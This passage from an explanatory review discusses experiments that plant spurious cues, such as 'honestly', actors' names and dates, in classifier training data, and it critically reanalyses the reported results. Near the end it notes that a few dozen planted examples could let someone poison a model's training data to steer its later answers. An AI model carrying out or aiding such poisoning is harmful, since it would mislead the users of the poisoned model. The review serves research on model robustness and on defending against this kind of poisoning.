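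A single insertion can sound odd too. Zhong and colleagues mixed 18 altered tweets with 18 real ones and asked their experts to tell them apart. The experts got 25 of the 36 right, compared with 18 expected from guessing. They called 7 of the altered tweets natural, compared with 14 of the real ones, and another 8 of the altered tweets reasonable but awkward. Most of the altered tweets were thus acceptable, but the insertions were noticeable even though tweets have loose grammar. Film reviews are usually more formal, so a misplaced "on" would probably stand out more, but "honestly" at the start of a sentence would not.

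A flip rate measures how often labels would change if every review gained the word, so the word's effect in ordinary use also depends on how common it is. If "honestly" has a flip rate of 4% and occurs in 2% of reviews, it changes the label of roughly 8 reviews in 10,000. Zhong and colleagues argue that even a flip rate of 1% is serious for common words, because a system that labels millions of tweets would get tens of thousands wrong. Their argument is strongest for function words, but most reviews already contain those, and adding one more "the" doesn't show how the existing ones affect the label. Measuring that requires removing words from reviews that people actually wrote.

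## Training on data with a planted word

Planting a filler word in the training reviews lets the experimenter control how strongly the word correlates with each label. Adding it only to the test reviews shows how a trained classifier reacts to the word, but doesn't give that control. If a classifier trained with the planted word uses it to predict sentiment, and an otherwise identical classifier trained without it doesn't, the planted correlation must be the cause.

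Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews. They trained BERT, three of Meta's Llama models and three methods designed to resist spurious cues on these reviews. They then tested each on reviews where the word followed its training pattern and on reviews where that pattern was reversed.

### "Honestly" as a sign of five stars

The training set had 1,900 reviews for each rating from one to five stars, and the test set had another 2,000 for each. Zhou and colleagues deleted every "honestly" that was already there. They then put the word at the start of a randomly chosen sentence, with a probability that depended on the rating:

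| Stars | Training and aligned test reviews | Reversed test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

The ratings stayed as the reviewers gave them, so the word predicts the rating without affecting it.

To interpret the results, it helps to know how well a classifier could do with this word alone. On the aligned reviews, the best rule is to give five stars to every review with "honestly" and one star to every review without it. That rule is right about all the one-star and five-star reviews and wrong about all the others. On clean reviews, where the word is missing, it gives everything one star. On the reversed reviews it gives one star to the five-star reviews and five stars to the one-star reviews. Since the ratings are equally common, its accuracy is easy to work out:

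| Test set | Reviews the rule gets right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | All one-star and five-star reviews | 40% |
| Clean | All one-star reviews | 20% |
| Reversed | None | 0% |

BERT scored 63.4% on the aligned reviews and 36.4% on the reversed ones, averaged over five training runs. It must have used the rest of the text, because no rule based only on "honestly" can exceed 40% on the aligned reviews. It must also have used "honestly", because the two test sets differ only in that word.

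Zhou and colleagues also estimated the word's influence with SHAP, which divides a prediction's score among the words of the text. Across 100 test reviews, "honestly" added an average of 1.58 to BERT's score for five stars and subtracted an average of 0.85 from its score for one star. Other words averaged within 0.01 of zero, but this exaggerates the contrast because words of praise and criticism cancel out in the average.

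### What the planted word costs on ordinary reviews

BERT scored 54.0% on the original, unaltered test reviews, according to Zhou and colleagues' appendix. This figure is a more relevant measure of the damage the planted word did than the 27-point difference between the aligned and reversed sets, because the reversed set is very unlike ordinary reviews. Half of its reviews contain "honestly", and the word is most misleading for the one-star and five-star reviews.

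That is 9.4 points below its aligned score, but this difference isn't the damage either, since the word helped BERT on the aligned reviews. The right comparison would be with a BERT trained on the same reviews without the planted word. The tables don't include one, but they do include versions trained with a weaker correlation, in which all the insertion probabilities were multiplied by 0.8 or 0.6. The test sets stayed the same. Accuracies are in percent:

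| Five-star training reviews with "honestly" | Aligned | Clean | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.4 | 54.0 | 36.4 |
| 80% | 62.8 | 59.1 | 54.2 |
| 60% | 61.4 | 61.0 | 58.6 |

The model in the last row hardly reacted to the word, and it classified 61.0% of the ordinary reviews correctly. Compared with that model, the strongest planting lowered BERT's accuracy on these reviews by about 7 points. The 27-point gap overstates that drop nearly fourfold.

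The aligned column has the opposite problem. Someone who tested these three models only on held-out reviews from the same source would choose the model in the first row, which does worst on ordinary reviews.

The contrast was even larger in a second dataset, short texts labelled with one of four emotions. BERT scored 91.4% on the aligned texts, 88.8% on the originals and only 20.3% on the reversed ones. Judged by accuracy on the original texts, the planted word did almost no harm, but macro-F1 fell from 0.834 on the aligned texts to 0.707 on the originals. Macro-F1 scores each class on its missed and false detections, then gives every class equal weight in the average, however many texts it has. The drop therefore suggests that the model did worse on the rarer emotions.

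### Evidence from a missing word

Planting "honestly" hurts accuracy even on reviews that don't contain it, because a classifier can also learn from the word's absence. At full strength, every five-star training review contained "honestly", so in the training data a review without the word never had five stars.

Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and experimenters plant a word in a random 75% of the positive reviews and a random 25% of the negative ones. The word then triples the odds that a review is positive, whatever its other words suggest, so the correct adjustment to the review's log-odds score is ln 3, or about +1.1. For a review without the word, the correct adjustment is about −1.1. Whether a bag-of-words classifier learns these adjustments depends on how it sets its weights.

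Logistic regression can make both adjustments by giving the word a weight of 2.2 and lowering its constant by 1.1. The version of naive Bayes that counts words gives the word a weight of 1.1 but keeps its constant at zero, because the constant depends only on the number of reviews in each class.

| | Added to a review with the word | Added to a review without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +1.1 | −1.1 |
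| Naive Bayes on word counts | +1.1 | 0 |

On clean reviews, logistic regression would therefore lower every score by 1.1 and turn some positive predictions negative. Naive Bayes would give nearly the same scores as if nobody had planted the word, but it would gain less on the aligned reviews because it uses only the word's presence and ignores its absence.

This is a difference between a generative classifier, which models how often each class produces each word, and a discriminative one, which fits the labels directly. It doesn't hold for every generative classifier, since a version of naive Bayes that also models which words are missing would make the same two adjustments as logistic regression. In practice, regularisation would shrink the weight of 2.2.

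Planted words also make naive Bayes look better than natural cues do. Naive Bayes counts each word as separate evidence, which is right for a word planted at random within each class, because the word is related to the rest of the review only through the label. A natural cue such as an actor's name often appears alongside the film's title and characters, which provide much the same evidence, so naive Bayes counts that evidence more than once.

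The effect of the missing word also explains why weakening the correlation in Zhou and colleagues' experiment helped so much. Multiplying every probability by 0.8 raises the share of five-star reviews among training reviews without "honestly" from zero to 6.7%, and in the 60% version the share is 11.4%. Among training reviews with the word, it is 40% in all three versions. About 380 five-star reviews without "honestly" were enough to reduce the gap between aligned and reversed accuracy from 27 points to about 9.

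### Synonyms and place names

A planted cue can also be a set of phrases. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 phrases, including "to be honest", "frankly speaking" and "in plain terms", and chose one at random for each insertion. BERT then scored 63.5% on the aligned reviews, 58.9% on the originals and 44.8% on the reversed ones. The effect was smaller than with "honestly" alone, probably because each phrase appeared in only about 320 training reviews, while "honestly" had appeared in 4,750.

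The same 15 phrases appeared in both training and testing, so BERT could have learned each one separately, as a bag-of-words classifier would. The experiment doesn't show that BERT learned what the phrases have in common.

A test with place names shows that BERT can extend a spurious cue to new words. Every review began with "I wrote this review in", followed by a country or a city, and in training the countries went with high ratings. The test reviews used 46 countries and 40 cities that did not occur in the planted training sentences. BERT still scored 65.0% on the aligned reviews and 38.1% on the reversed ones, so it had learned to associate countries in general with high ratings. This cue would have had almost no effect on a bag-of-words classifier, which has no useful weight for a name it hasn't seen, because the rest of the sentence is the same in every review. BERT could generalize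 the cue because it had learned during pretraining to distinguish countries from cities.

### Larger models and robust training methods

The results for the single word "honestly" at full strength cover all seven models. Accuracies are in percent, and the last two columns give macro-F1:

| Model | Aligned | Clean | Reversed | Macro-F1, aligned | Macro-F1, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.4 | 54.0 | 36.4 | 0.625 | 0.314 |
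| Llama2-7b | 71.9 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 0.514 | 0.472 |
| Llama2-13b | 72.7 | 17.6 | 16.9 | 0.723 | 0.161 |
| Llama3-8b | 72.6 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 0.555 | 0.456 |
| A2R | 53.3 | 48.1 | 43.6 | 0.536 | 0.438 |
| CR | 55.5 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 0.533 | 0.324 |
| AFR | 64.1 | 51.6 | 36.9 | 0.638 | 0.329 |

Llama2-13b has by far the largest drop, but its figures can't all be right if they describe one model tested on the same 10,000 reviews. About 5,000 of the aligned reviews don't contain "honestly", so they are identical to those in the clean set, except for the few where Zhou and colleagues had deleted a natural "honestly". The model classified only 1,760 of the 10,000 clean reviews correctly. Even if it had classified every aligned review with "honestly" correctly, its aligned accuracy could have been only slightly above 67.6%, but the reported figure is 72.7%. The appendix also has a division-by-zero error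 in place of this model's variance, which suggests a single training run. These results are therefore not sound evidence that a larger model is more easily misled.

The other two Llama models lost only 5 or 6 points of accuracy between the aligned and reversed reviews, and their clean accuracy was close to 70%. Macro-F1 is usually close to accuracy when classes are equally common, as it is for BERT. Llama3-8b, however, has a macro-F1 of 0.555 and an accuracy of 72.6%. One possible explanation is that these models write their ratings as text, and the scoring program counted a stray answer such as "0" as an extra class with an F1 of zero. Two extra classes would reduce an average F1 of 0.72 to 0.51. Accuracy is therefore the safer measure for these models.

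The Llama models did not resist the word in every dataset either. On the emotion texts, Llama2-7b scored 86.8% aligned, 86.0% clean and 37.9% reversed. That training set had only 1,619 texts, compared with 9,500 Yelp reviews, and the researchers used a higher learning rate. Either difference could have contributed to the low reversed score, but the Yelp results alone would still give too favourable an impression of these models.

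A2R and CR try to select the parts of a text that justify the label and to classify from those. Both lost less accuracy than BERT when the word's pattern was reversed. But all three robust methods, which are designed to reduce reliance on spurious cues, did worse than plain BERT on ordinary reviews. In this experiment, a user who mostly receives ordinary reviews would have been better off with plain BERT.

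A2R selects whole sentences, and its results depended on where the cue was. Its accuracy hardly changed when the cue was a country mentioned in a separate sentence (50.5% against 50.1%). "Honestly" began a sentence from the review, so selecting that sentence also meant keeping the word.

AFR starts with a fully fine-tuned BERT and retrains only its last layer, giving more weight to training examples that the original model predicted poorly. This should help when some examples contradict the cue. With the cue at full strength, though, no one-star reviews contained "honestly" and all five-star reviews did, so AFR had no counterexamples to emphasise among those reviews. Its gap of 27 points was as large as BERT's.

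### Names in a few dozen reviews

Zhou and colleagues put "honestly" in half of their training reviews, far more than would contain it naturally. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted much rarer cues. They replaced actors' names in IMDB reviews so that one actor's name appeared in positive reviews and another's in negative ones. For both training and testing, they used two-sentence excerpts, chosen around a name if the review had one. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 24,862 excerpts and tested it on about 10,000 others, each with the original name, the positive actor's name and the negative actor's name in turn.

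When 0.3% of the training excerpts (about 75) contained a planted name, the test accuracies were as follows, in percent:

| Correct label | Negative actor | Original name | Positive actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54.3 | 84.1 | 96.8 |
| Negative | 87.4 | 69.9 | 33.4 |

A name that contradicted the review's opinion lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. When 1% of the training excerpts contained planted names, GPT-2 misclassified every excerpt whose name contradicted its label. Eshuijs and colleagues also found a significant effect at 0.1%, or about 25 excerpts.

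At the 0.1% frequency, an actor's name that appeared with its usual label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points when the name contradicted the label. With 25 excerpts, that means 20 with one label and 5 with the other, for a z-statistic of 3.0. Gardner and colleagues' threshold for a large vocabulary was close to 5, so their test would have missed this cue.

Two-sentence excerpts probably exaggerate the effect, because they contain fewer opinion words than a full review to outweigh the name. GPT-2's accuracy with the original names was only 77%. Still, the experiment shows that even an uncommon cue can be dangerous, which Zhou and colleagues' design could not show.

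A rare cue also lowers overall accuracy far less. Almost all reviews lack the planted name, so its absence barely helps predict the label. Suppose the two names occur in 0.3% of new excerpts, equally often with each label. At the accuracies in the table, relying on the names lowers accuracy by 33 points on excerpts where they point to the wrong label and raises it by 15 points where they point to the right one. Overall accuracy would fall by about 0.03 points, too little for an ordinary test to detect, even though the classifier would make many more errors on reviews of films with those actors.

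Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that processed the names. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and found a few in the later layers that attended strongly to a planted name and pushed the output towards its label. To test the effect of these heads, they ran positive reviews containing a random name, but copied in the internal signals that the negative actor's name would have sent through the first layer and those heads. Accuracy was 83.1% with the random name, 63.5% with the negative actor's name, and 72.1% with the random name and the copied signals.

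A small part of the network therefore accounted for more than half of the effect. It added evidence for one label when the name appeared, somewhat like a word's weight in a linear classifier. The rest of the sentence had little influence on this, so a network that can use context may not do so for every word.

### Planted tokens as an answer key

A planted cue is useful for checking methods meant to explain a classifier's predictions, because the cue's location is known. Salience methods score each word by its contribution to a prediction. On a normal review, nobody knows the correct scores, and different methods often disagree.

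*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes a test for these methods. The two researchers and their colleagues at Google added two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", to some SST-2 sentences. If a sentence contained both, their order determined its label regardless of the opinion expressed, so "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" was labelled negative. Some other sentences contained only one of the words and kept their original label, so the model had to learn the pair and its order.

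They first checked that BERT had learned the rule. It got 100% of the altered test sentences right, while a BERT trained on the original data did no better than chance. This comparison is missing from Zhou and colleagues' tables. Here it proves that the model needed both words, so an explanation method that works should rank both at the top. The precision score is the share of the planted words that it did:

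| Method | How it scores a word | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | Size of the output's sensitivity to small changes in the word's internal representation | 1.00 |
| LIME | Hides words at random and fits a linear model to the predictions | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up the sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one | 0.71 |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies the sensitivity by the representation itself | 0.31 |

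All the methods found single planted words easily. The pair was harder to find, and a bag-of-words classifier could not have learned it because it ignores word order. The ranking of the methods changed with the model and the dataset, so Gradient L2's perfect score for BERT on SST-2 is not a reason to recommend it in general.

An explanation method that passes this test can find a cue that fully determines the label, but it may still miss "the" in a review where the word occurs a dozen times and each occurrence moves the score slightly. Veitch and colleagues planted a cue closer to that case by altering the spelling of common function words throughout Amazon reviews. They used it to test methods for making a classifier ignore a cue the experimenter already knows.

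### Dates, countries and LoRA

Zhou and colleagues adapted their Llama models with a form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation) rather than full fine-tuning. LoRA is a common method that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. The rank determines how many parameters are added. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted dates, country names and formatting tags in training texts to test whether models adapted this way pick up spurious cues.

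In their simplest experiment, every IMDB training review with one of the labels contained a single date, and no review with the other label did. They then put a date into all 25,000 test reviews:

| Training data | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| No planted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in negative reviews | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in positive reviews | 512 | 24,488 |

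The date outweighed the rest of the review in nearly every case. The date and the opinion predicted the training labels about equally well, so training on those labels didn't favor the opinion. The model learned to use the date, which is probably easier to detect. When two features are equally predictive, which one a model uses can depend on the model, how it is trained and how conspicuous each feature is in the text. We therefore can't infer from a result for dates whether a model would rely on the opinion or on something less conspicuous, such as a slightly higher frequency of "the".

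Most of Mateos Salles and colleagues' other results are differences between accuracy on texts with an aligned cue and accuracy on clean texts. These differences measure how much the cue helped, so they can't be compared with the gaps between aligned and reversed accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' tables. They are also hard to interpret without the clean accuracy, because a model that already classifies nearly every review correctly has little to gain from a planted date, even if it would follow a misleading one.

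One can make these figures more informative with some arithmetic. In the experiments with heavier planting, dates made up 10% of the words in half of the reviews with one label. An average IMDB review would contain more than twenty. If the test reviews followed the same pattern, only a quarter of a balanced test set changed, so multiplying the reported gap by four gives the net share of those reviews that the dates corrected:

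| Model | LoRA rank | Gap in points | Net share of altered reviews corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake-arctic-embed-xs, 22 million parameters | 1 | 20.1 | 81% |
| Snowflake-arctic-embed-xs | 64 | 7.0 | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 0.95 | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64 | 0.85 | 3% |

Mateos Salles and colleagues interpret the smaller gaps at higher ranks as greater robustness. The gaps could also be smaller because the model performs better on clean reviews at those ranks, which leaves fewer errors for the dates to correct. If Llama-3-8B misclassified only 4% of clean reviews, dates that corrected all of those errors would produce a gap of about one point. Unlike the gap between aligned and clean accuracy, the experiment with dates in every test review shows how a model behaves when the cue is misleading.

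When the researchers planted only one token per review, the gap instead grew with rank, at least in the 22-million-parameter model they examined closely. The much larger Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a gap of 12.3 points with the heavier planting. By the same arithmetic, it must have misclassified at least 49% of the affected positive reviews when they contained no dates. That error rate is so high for IMDB that the fine-tuning may have gone wrong, which makes the result weak evidence about large models in general.

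The problem extends beyond LoRA, despite the paper's title. BERT and GPT-2 also learned planted cues, and Mateos Salles and colleagues found similar effects with a variant of LoRA. None of these models is current, and a company that uses a large language model today may not fine-tune it.

In that case, the model might still pick up a cue from labelled examples in its prompt (in-context learning). *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) reports that planted cues did not carry over in this way, but its experiments used image classifiers, with visual marks as the cues. They don't show whether a few example reviews containing "honestly" would mislead a current language model.

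### How planted cues compare with natural ones

All of these experiments show that a model can learn to follow a word that has nothing to do with the label, and a few dozen examples were enough for the actors' names. Someone who can add texts to a training set could therefore create such a cue deliberately and use it later to influence the model's answers, which is why Mateos Salles and colleagues treat their results as a security problem.

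Most planted cues are much stronger than the natural ones researchers have measured, and the experiments don't show that ordinary review data contain cues as strong. "Honestly" can be compared with the stop words in Liusie and colleagues' study by leaving out three-star reviews and counting one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive. The planted word then appears in 87.5% of positive reviews and 12.5% of negative ones, so it alone predicts the label correctly 87.5% of the time. In Liusie and colleagues' log-ratio test, all the stop words together reached at most 70.4%.

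Even the weakest version of Zhou and colleagues' cue would predict 72.5% of the labels in this comparison, but BERT's accuracy fell by less than 3 points when they reversed the cue. A single natural filler word with a much weaker association with one label may well have too small an effect to measure in a fine-tuned BERT, although many such words could have a measurable effect together.

Actors' names are a more worrying case, because natural data can contain rare words that nearly always occur with one label. An actor whose only film was badly reviewed could be named in 25 negative reviews and no positive ones. But those reviews would also contain the film's title, its plot and plenty of criticism, all of which also predict the label. Eshuijs and colleagues put one name into excerpts about many different films, so the excerpts had only the name and their label in common.

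Researchers could measure the effect of natural cues more realistically by matching the planted word to a real one. Suppose "honestly" occurs in 400 training reviews, 230 of them positive. Researchers could insert a neutral made-up word into 400 other reviews with the same split, and a second made-up word into another 400 with an equal split as a control. If a model trained on these data reacted no differently to the two made-up words, an imbalance as small as that of "honestly" would be too weak to matter on its own, at least for that model and amount of training data.

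## Editing reviews to flip the sentiment or remove a cue

Experimenters plant words to test how a classifier handles a correlation they have deliberately made strong. To test how much it relies on the correlations in ordinary reviews, they can edit the test reviews in two ways. They can reverse the opinion and leave the rest of the text alone, so that every unchanged word now appears under the other label. Or they can remove a suspected cue and keep the opinion, in which case the prediction should stay the same.

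### Reviews with the opposite opinion

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDB reviews, half of them positive. Each revised review had to fit the opposite label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. Two workers revised each review. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2% and randomly kept one for each original. That left 2,440 pairs, including 488 for testing.

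Some workers changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" or replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing". Others put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm, or turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic". A review rarely has one obvious set of words to change. When two workers edited the same review, they both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either one changed. In the longest reviews, this overlap was 16.2%.

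Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on originals, on revisions or on both. The support vector machine and naive Bayes used TF-IDF word counts. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on the original test reviews and the second is accuracy on the revised ones, in percent:

| Training reviews | Support vector machine | Naive Bayes | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 74.9 / 47.3 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
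| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 / 91.2 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 83.7 / 87.3 | 86.1 / 91.2 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 84.3 / 42.8 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 87.8 / 76.2 | 85.2 / 48.4 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

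The accuracy of the support vector machine trained on 1,700 original reviews fell from 80.0% on originals to 51.0% on revised reviews. Although the paper describes this as the level of random guessing, the classifier was not guessing. Every revised review has the opposite label to its original, so a classifier that kept all its predictions the same would be right only on the 20% of reviews it had previously got wrong. To reach 51.0%, the support vector machine must have changed its prediction on at least 31% of the reviews, though many edits did not affect it enough to change the prediction.

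In the revised reviews, every word that the workers left alone has its correlation with sentiment reversed. If 60% of the original reviews containing "horror" are negative and nobody edits the word, then 60% of the revised reviews containing it are positive. As with Zhou and colleagues' reversed reviews, the drop in accuracy is therefore much larger than the drop such cues would cause on ordinary reviews.

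Kaushik and colleagues attribute the fall to words like these. Their linear models gave large weights to function words such as "it" and "has", to the genre terms "romantic" (positive) and "horror" (negative), and to "script", "minutes" and "life". TF-IDF is meant to suppress words that occur in nearly every review, such as "it", but the researchers used scikit-learn, whose default formula adds one to the logarithm, so common words keep an IDF factor of at least one.

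### Why an unedited opinion word has the same effect

Some of the untouched words express opinions, and these also count against a classifier when the label is reversed. Suppose a classifier has the weights "honestly" +0.7, "great" +0.9, "superb" +1.1, "joy" +0.8, "weak" −0.6, "can't" −0.4, "save" −0.5 and "mess" −0.9, with every other word and the constant at zero. Here are two invented positive reviews and their revisions:

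- "Honestly, great songs and a superb cast make it a joy" becomes "Honestly, great songs and a superb cast can't save this mess".
- "Honestly, a great film" becomes "Honestly, a weak film".

| Review | Original score | Revised score | Revised score without "honestly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs and cast | +3.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Great film | +1.6 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

The classifier wrongly labels both revisions positive. In the shorter review, "honestly" causes the mistake, and without it the score would be negative. In the longer one, deleting "honestly" doesn't fix the label, because "great" and "superb" still add 2.0. Those words praise only the songs and the cast. A classifier with no spurious cues would also mislabel the longer review if it could only add up word scores.

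The 51.0% accuracy does not distinguish between the two mistakes. It also includes cases where the workers' new words had little or no weight because they were rare in the training reviews. A linear classifier scores each revised review by summing the contributions of its untouched opinion words, its other untouched words and its new words. These contributions are therefore easy to separate, but the table of accuracies gives only the combined result.

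A further experiment came closer to isolating the untouched text. The researchers deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews, trained classifiers on the remainder, and tested them on complete original reviews. The support vector machine got 57.8% right, naive Bayes 59.1% and the LSTM 60.2%, while BERT, at 49.2%, did no better than chance. The remainder therefore predicts the label slightly, but it would contain "great songs and a superb cast" as well as "honestly", so the 8 to 10 points above chance don't measure spurious cues either.

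### Edits by experts

Paid workers might have made careless or ambiguous changes that would confuse people too. To check this, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) revised the same 488 test reviews themselves for *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a test example together with slightly altered versions of it, usually with a different correct label. For IMDB, each set has one altered review. Three researchers spent about 70 hours revising these and another 100 reviews, about seven minutes per review.

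BERT classified 93.8% of the original reviews correctly and 84.2% of the altered ones. Researchers who hadn't written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the altered reviews in a sample of at least 100 pairs, so the two sets were about equally easy for people. The experts' edits seem to have been harder for BERT than the crowd workers'. In the earlier experiment, the BERT model with the closest accuracy on the originals (93.2%) classified 88.3% of the crowd workers' revisions correctly.

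Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of pairs in which the model labels both reviews correctly. For IMDB it was 77.8%, about the lowest value possible given the two accuracies. If BERT had often mislabeled both reviews in a pair, its errors would have fallen in fewer pairs and consistency would have been higher. So nearly all its errors were in pairs where it gave both reviews the same label, which happened in about 22% of pairs.

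One of the published edits suggests that a classifier can fail on an edited review for a reason unrelated to filler words. In the original negative review, the writer had high hopes for a film despite a bad review in the paper, was "extremely tolerant" and felt sick by the end. The expert changed only "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy". The word "bad" stayed because it describes the newspaper's opinion. In a bag-of-words classifier, "amused" and "happy" have to outweigh "bad" before the score can become positive. Failing on this review shows that the classifier can't tell whose opinion a word expresses, which is a real defect but a different one from relying on a spurious cue.

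Success on such pairs is weak evidence that a model ignores spurious cues. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a misplaced decision boundary but can't confirm a correct one, because it contains only a few of the possible edits. BERT could classify both versions of a review correctly even if "honestly" pushed its prediction slightly toward positive, as long as the workers' edits had a larger effect.

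### Training on both versions

Adding the revised reviews to the training data had a much clearer effect than testing on them. The support vector machine trained on 1,700 pairs of original and revised reviews classified 87.3% of the revised reviews correctly, compared with 54.3% after training on the same total number of original reviews. Its accuracy on original reviews fell by only 1.4 points. BERT's fell by 1.7, while naive Bayes and the LSTM improved.

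This works because each review is paired with a revision of the opposite sentiment, so a word that nobody edits appears in as many positive reviews as negative ones. Editors therefore don't need to know in advance which words are cues. For example, 230 of the 400 reviews containing "honestly" are positive. If every revision keeps the word, the revisions add 170 positive reviews and 230 negative ones, bringing both totals to 400. The word's naive Bayes weight then drops from 0.30 to zero, provided the positive and negative reviews still contain the same total number of words.

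Revised reviews only partly cancel a word's link to sentiment when most originals have no revision. With 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions, a word that appeared in positive reviews 57.5% of the time would still do so 56.3% of the time. That would explain why naive Bayes, trained on this mixture, classified only 48.4% of the revised reviews correctly.

Pairing also weakens opinion words that the editors leave in place. Suppose "superb" occurs in 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, giving it a weight of ln 9, or 2.2. When the editors reverse the reviews, they replace the word in half of the 90 positive ones and keep it everywhere else. The original and edited reviews together then have "superb" in 100 positive reviews and 55 negative ones, and its weight falls to 0.6. The word is still as reliable as before in ordinary reviews, so the lower weight makes the classifier underuse good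 evidence.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse this kind of editing in a linear model. Each text has genuine features, whose relation to the label stays fixed, and spurious features, whose relation to it can change. If the editors shift every genuine feature to its average value under the opposite label, the trained model ignores the spurious features, as intended. If they shift only some, the model also ignores the genuine features they left unchanged, because it can't distinguish them from spurious ones.

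Such a model can end up worse than one trained without any edits. Joshi and He measure the strength of the genuine features by the squared distance between the classes' average values. In their simplest case, they say the edits do harm when the edited features account for less than about 77% of that strength, though working through their stated assumptions gives a threshold of 50%. With either threshold, minimal edits risk doing harm, because workers told to change as little as possible will leave many opinion words alone.

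Their experiments used sentence pairs and yes-or-no questions rather than reviews. On SNLI, they trained RoBERTa on pairs that workers had edited only by inserting words. It scored 79.3% on other pairs edited this way, but 55.0% on pairs edited by changing a negation. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 69.3% on the negation pairs. When they included more kinds of edit but kept the amount of data fixed, accuracy on another dataset rose.

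Editors can also strengthen an existing cue. In SNLI, pairs with "no" or "not" are often contradictions, and workers who had to create a contradiction often added such a word. Models trained on the edited pairs then scored 55.7% on pairs that contained a negation but no contradiction, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

The revised IMDB reviews show traces of the editing too. BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When workers made negative reviews positive, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". This habit may partly explain why the support vector machine trained on revised reviews scored 91.2% on them, while the one trained on originals scored 80.0% on originals. The high scores on revised reviews after training on both sets may therefore come partly from learning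 the workers' word choices.

Tests on unedited reviews avoid this problem. Kaushik and colleagues trained five models on either the 1,700 pairs or 3,400 ordinary IMDB reviews, then tested them on three other sources of text. Training on the pairs gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Yelp reviews, naive Bayes rose from 77.5% to 89.6% and BERT from 85.3% to 89.4%. This is good evidence that the models learned something general about sentiment from the edits, but it doesn't show that they improved by ignoring words like "horror". The revisions could also have helped by giving the models more examples of ways to express an opinion about the same film.

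The advantage over ordinary data may not extend to other tasks. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage for sentence pairs. For sentiment, freer rewriting may work better than minimal edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model write versions with larger changes, and training on these worked better than training on the hand-made edits in some settings. This fits Joshi and He's finding that a greater variety of edits helps.

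### Removing a cue and keeping the opinion

Removing a word avoids the main ambiguity of reversed reviews, because the correct label stays the same. *UNMASK* automated the whole procedure with language models. GPT-4o looked at training texts without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a short program that tests whether a text has the pattern. Statistical tests then selected ten patterns per dataset that were strongly correlated with a label. GPT-4o rewrote texts to remove the patterns without changing the label, a program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the label. *UNMASK* found almost no effect when it removed words from reviews.

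For each rewritten review, the researchers measured the change in BERT's probability for the label that the pattern usually accompanies. They counted the model as using a pattern only if removing it lowered that probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change was statistically significant. None of the five patterns tested on SST-2 or the eight tested on IMDB met this standard. The average change was only 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

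The method can detect large effects in other data, so the result for reviews isn't simply a failure to detect anything. On pairs of sentences, it showed that BERT used nine of ten patterns. On online comments labelled as toxic or not, removing patterns such as religious or racial terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 percentage points.

The patterns selected for reviews are nearly all opinion words:

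| Dataset | Examples of selected patterns |
|---|---|
| IMDB, negative | "stupid", "crap"; "bad", "worst"; "disappoint", "bored" |
| IMDB, positive | "superb", "excellent", "wonderful"; "brilliant", "amazing"; "favorite" |
| SST-2, negative | "awful", "horrible"; "cheap", "lazy"; "not enough", "too much" |
| SST-2, positive | "best", "terrific"; "love", "enjoy"; "great", "lovely" |

"Not enough" and "too much" come closest to function words, but they express complaints, and this pattern occurred in only 0.8% of the negative sentences. The result is therefore not evidence about "the", "it" or "honestly". Sentiment words correlate with the label because they express the sentiment, so the paper treats the finding mainly as a check on its method.

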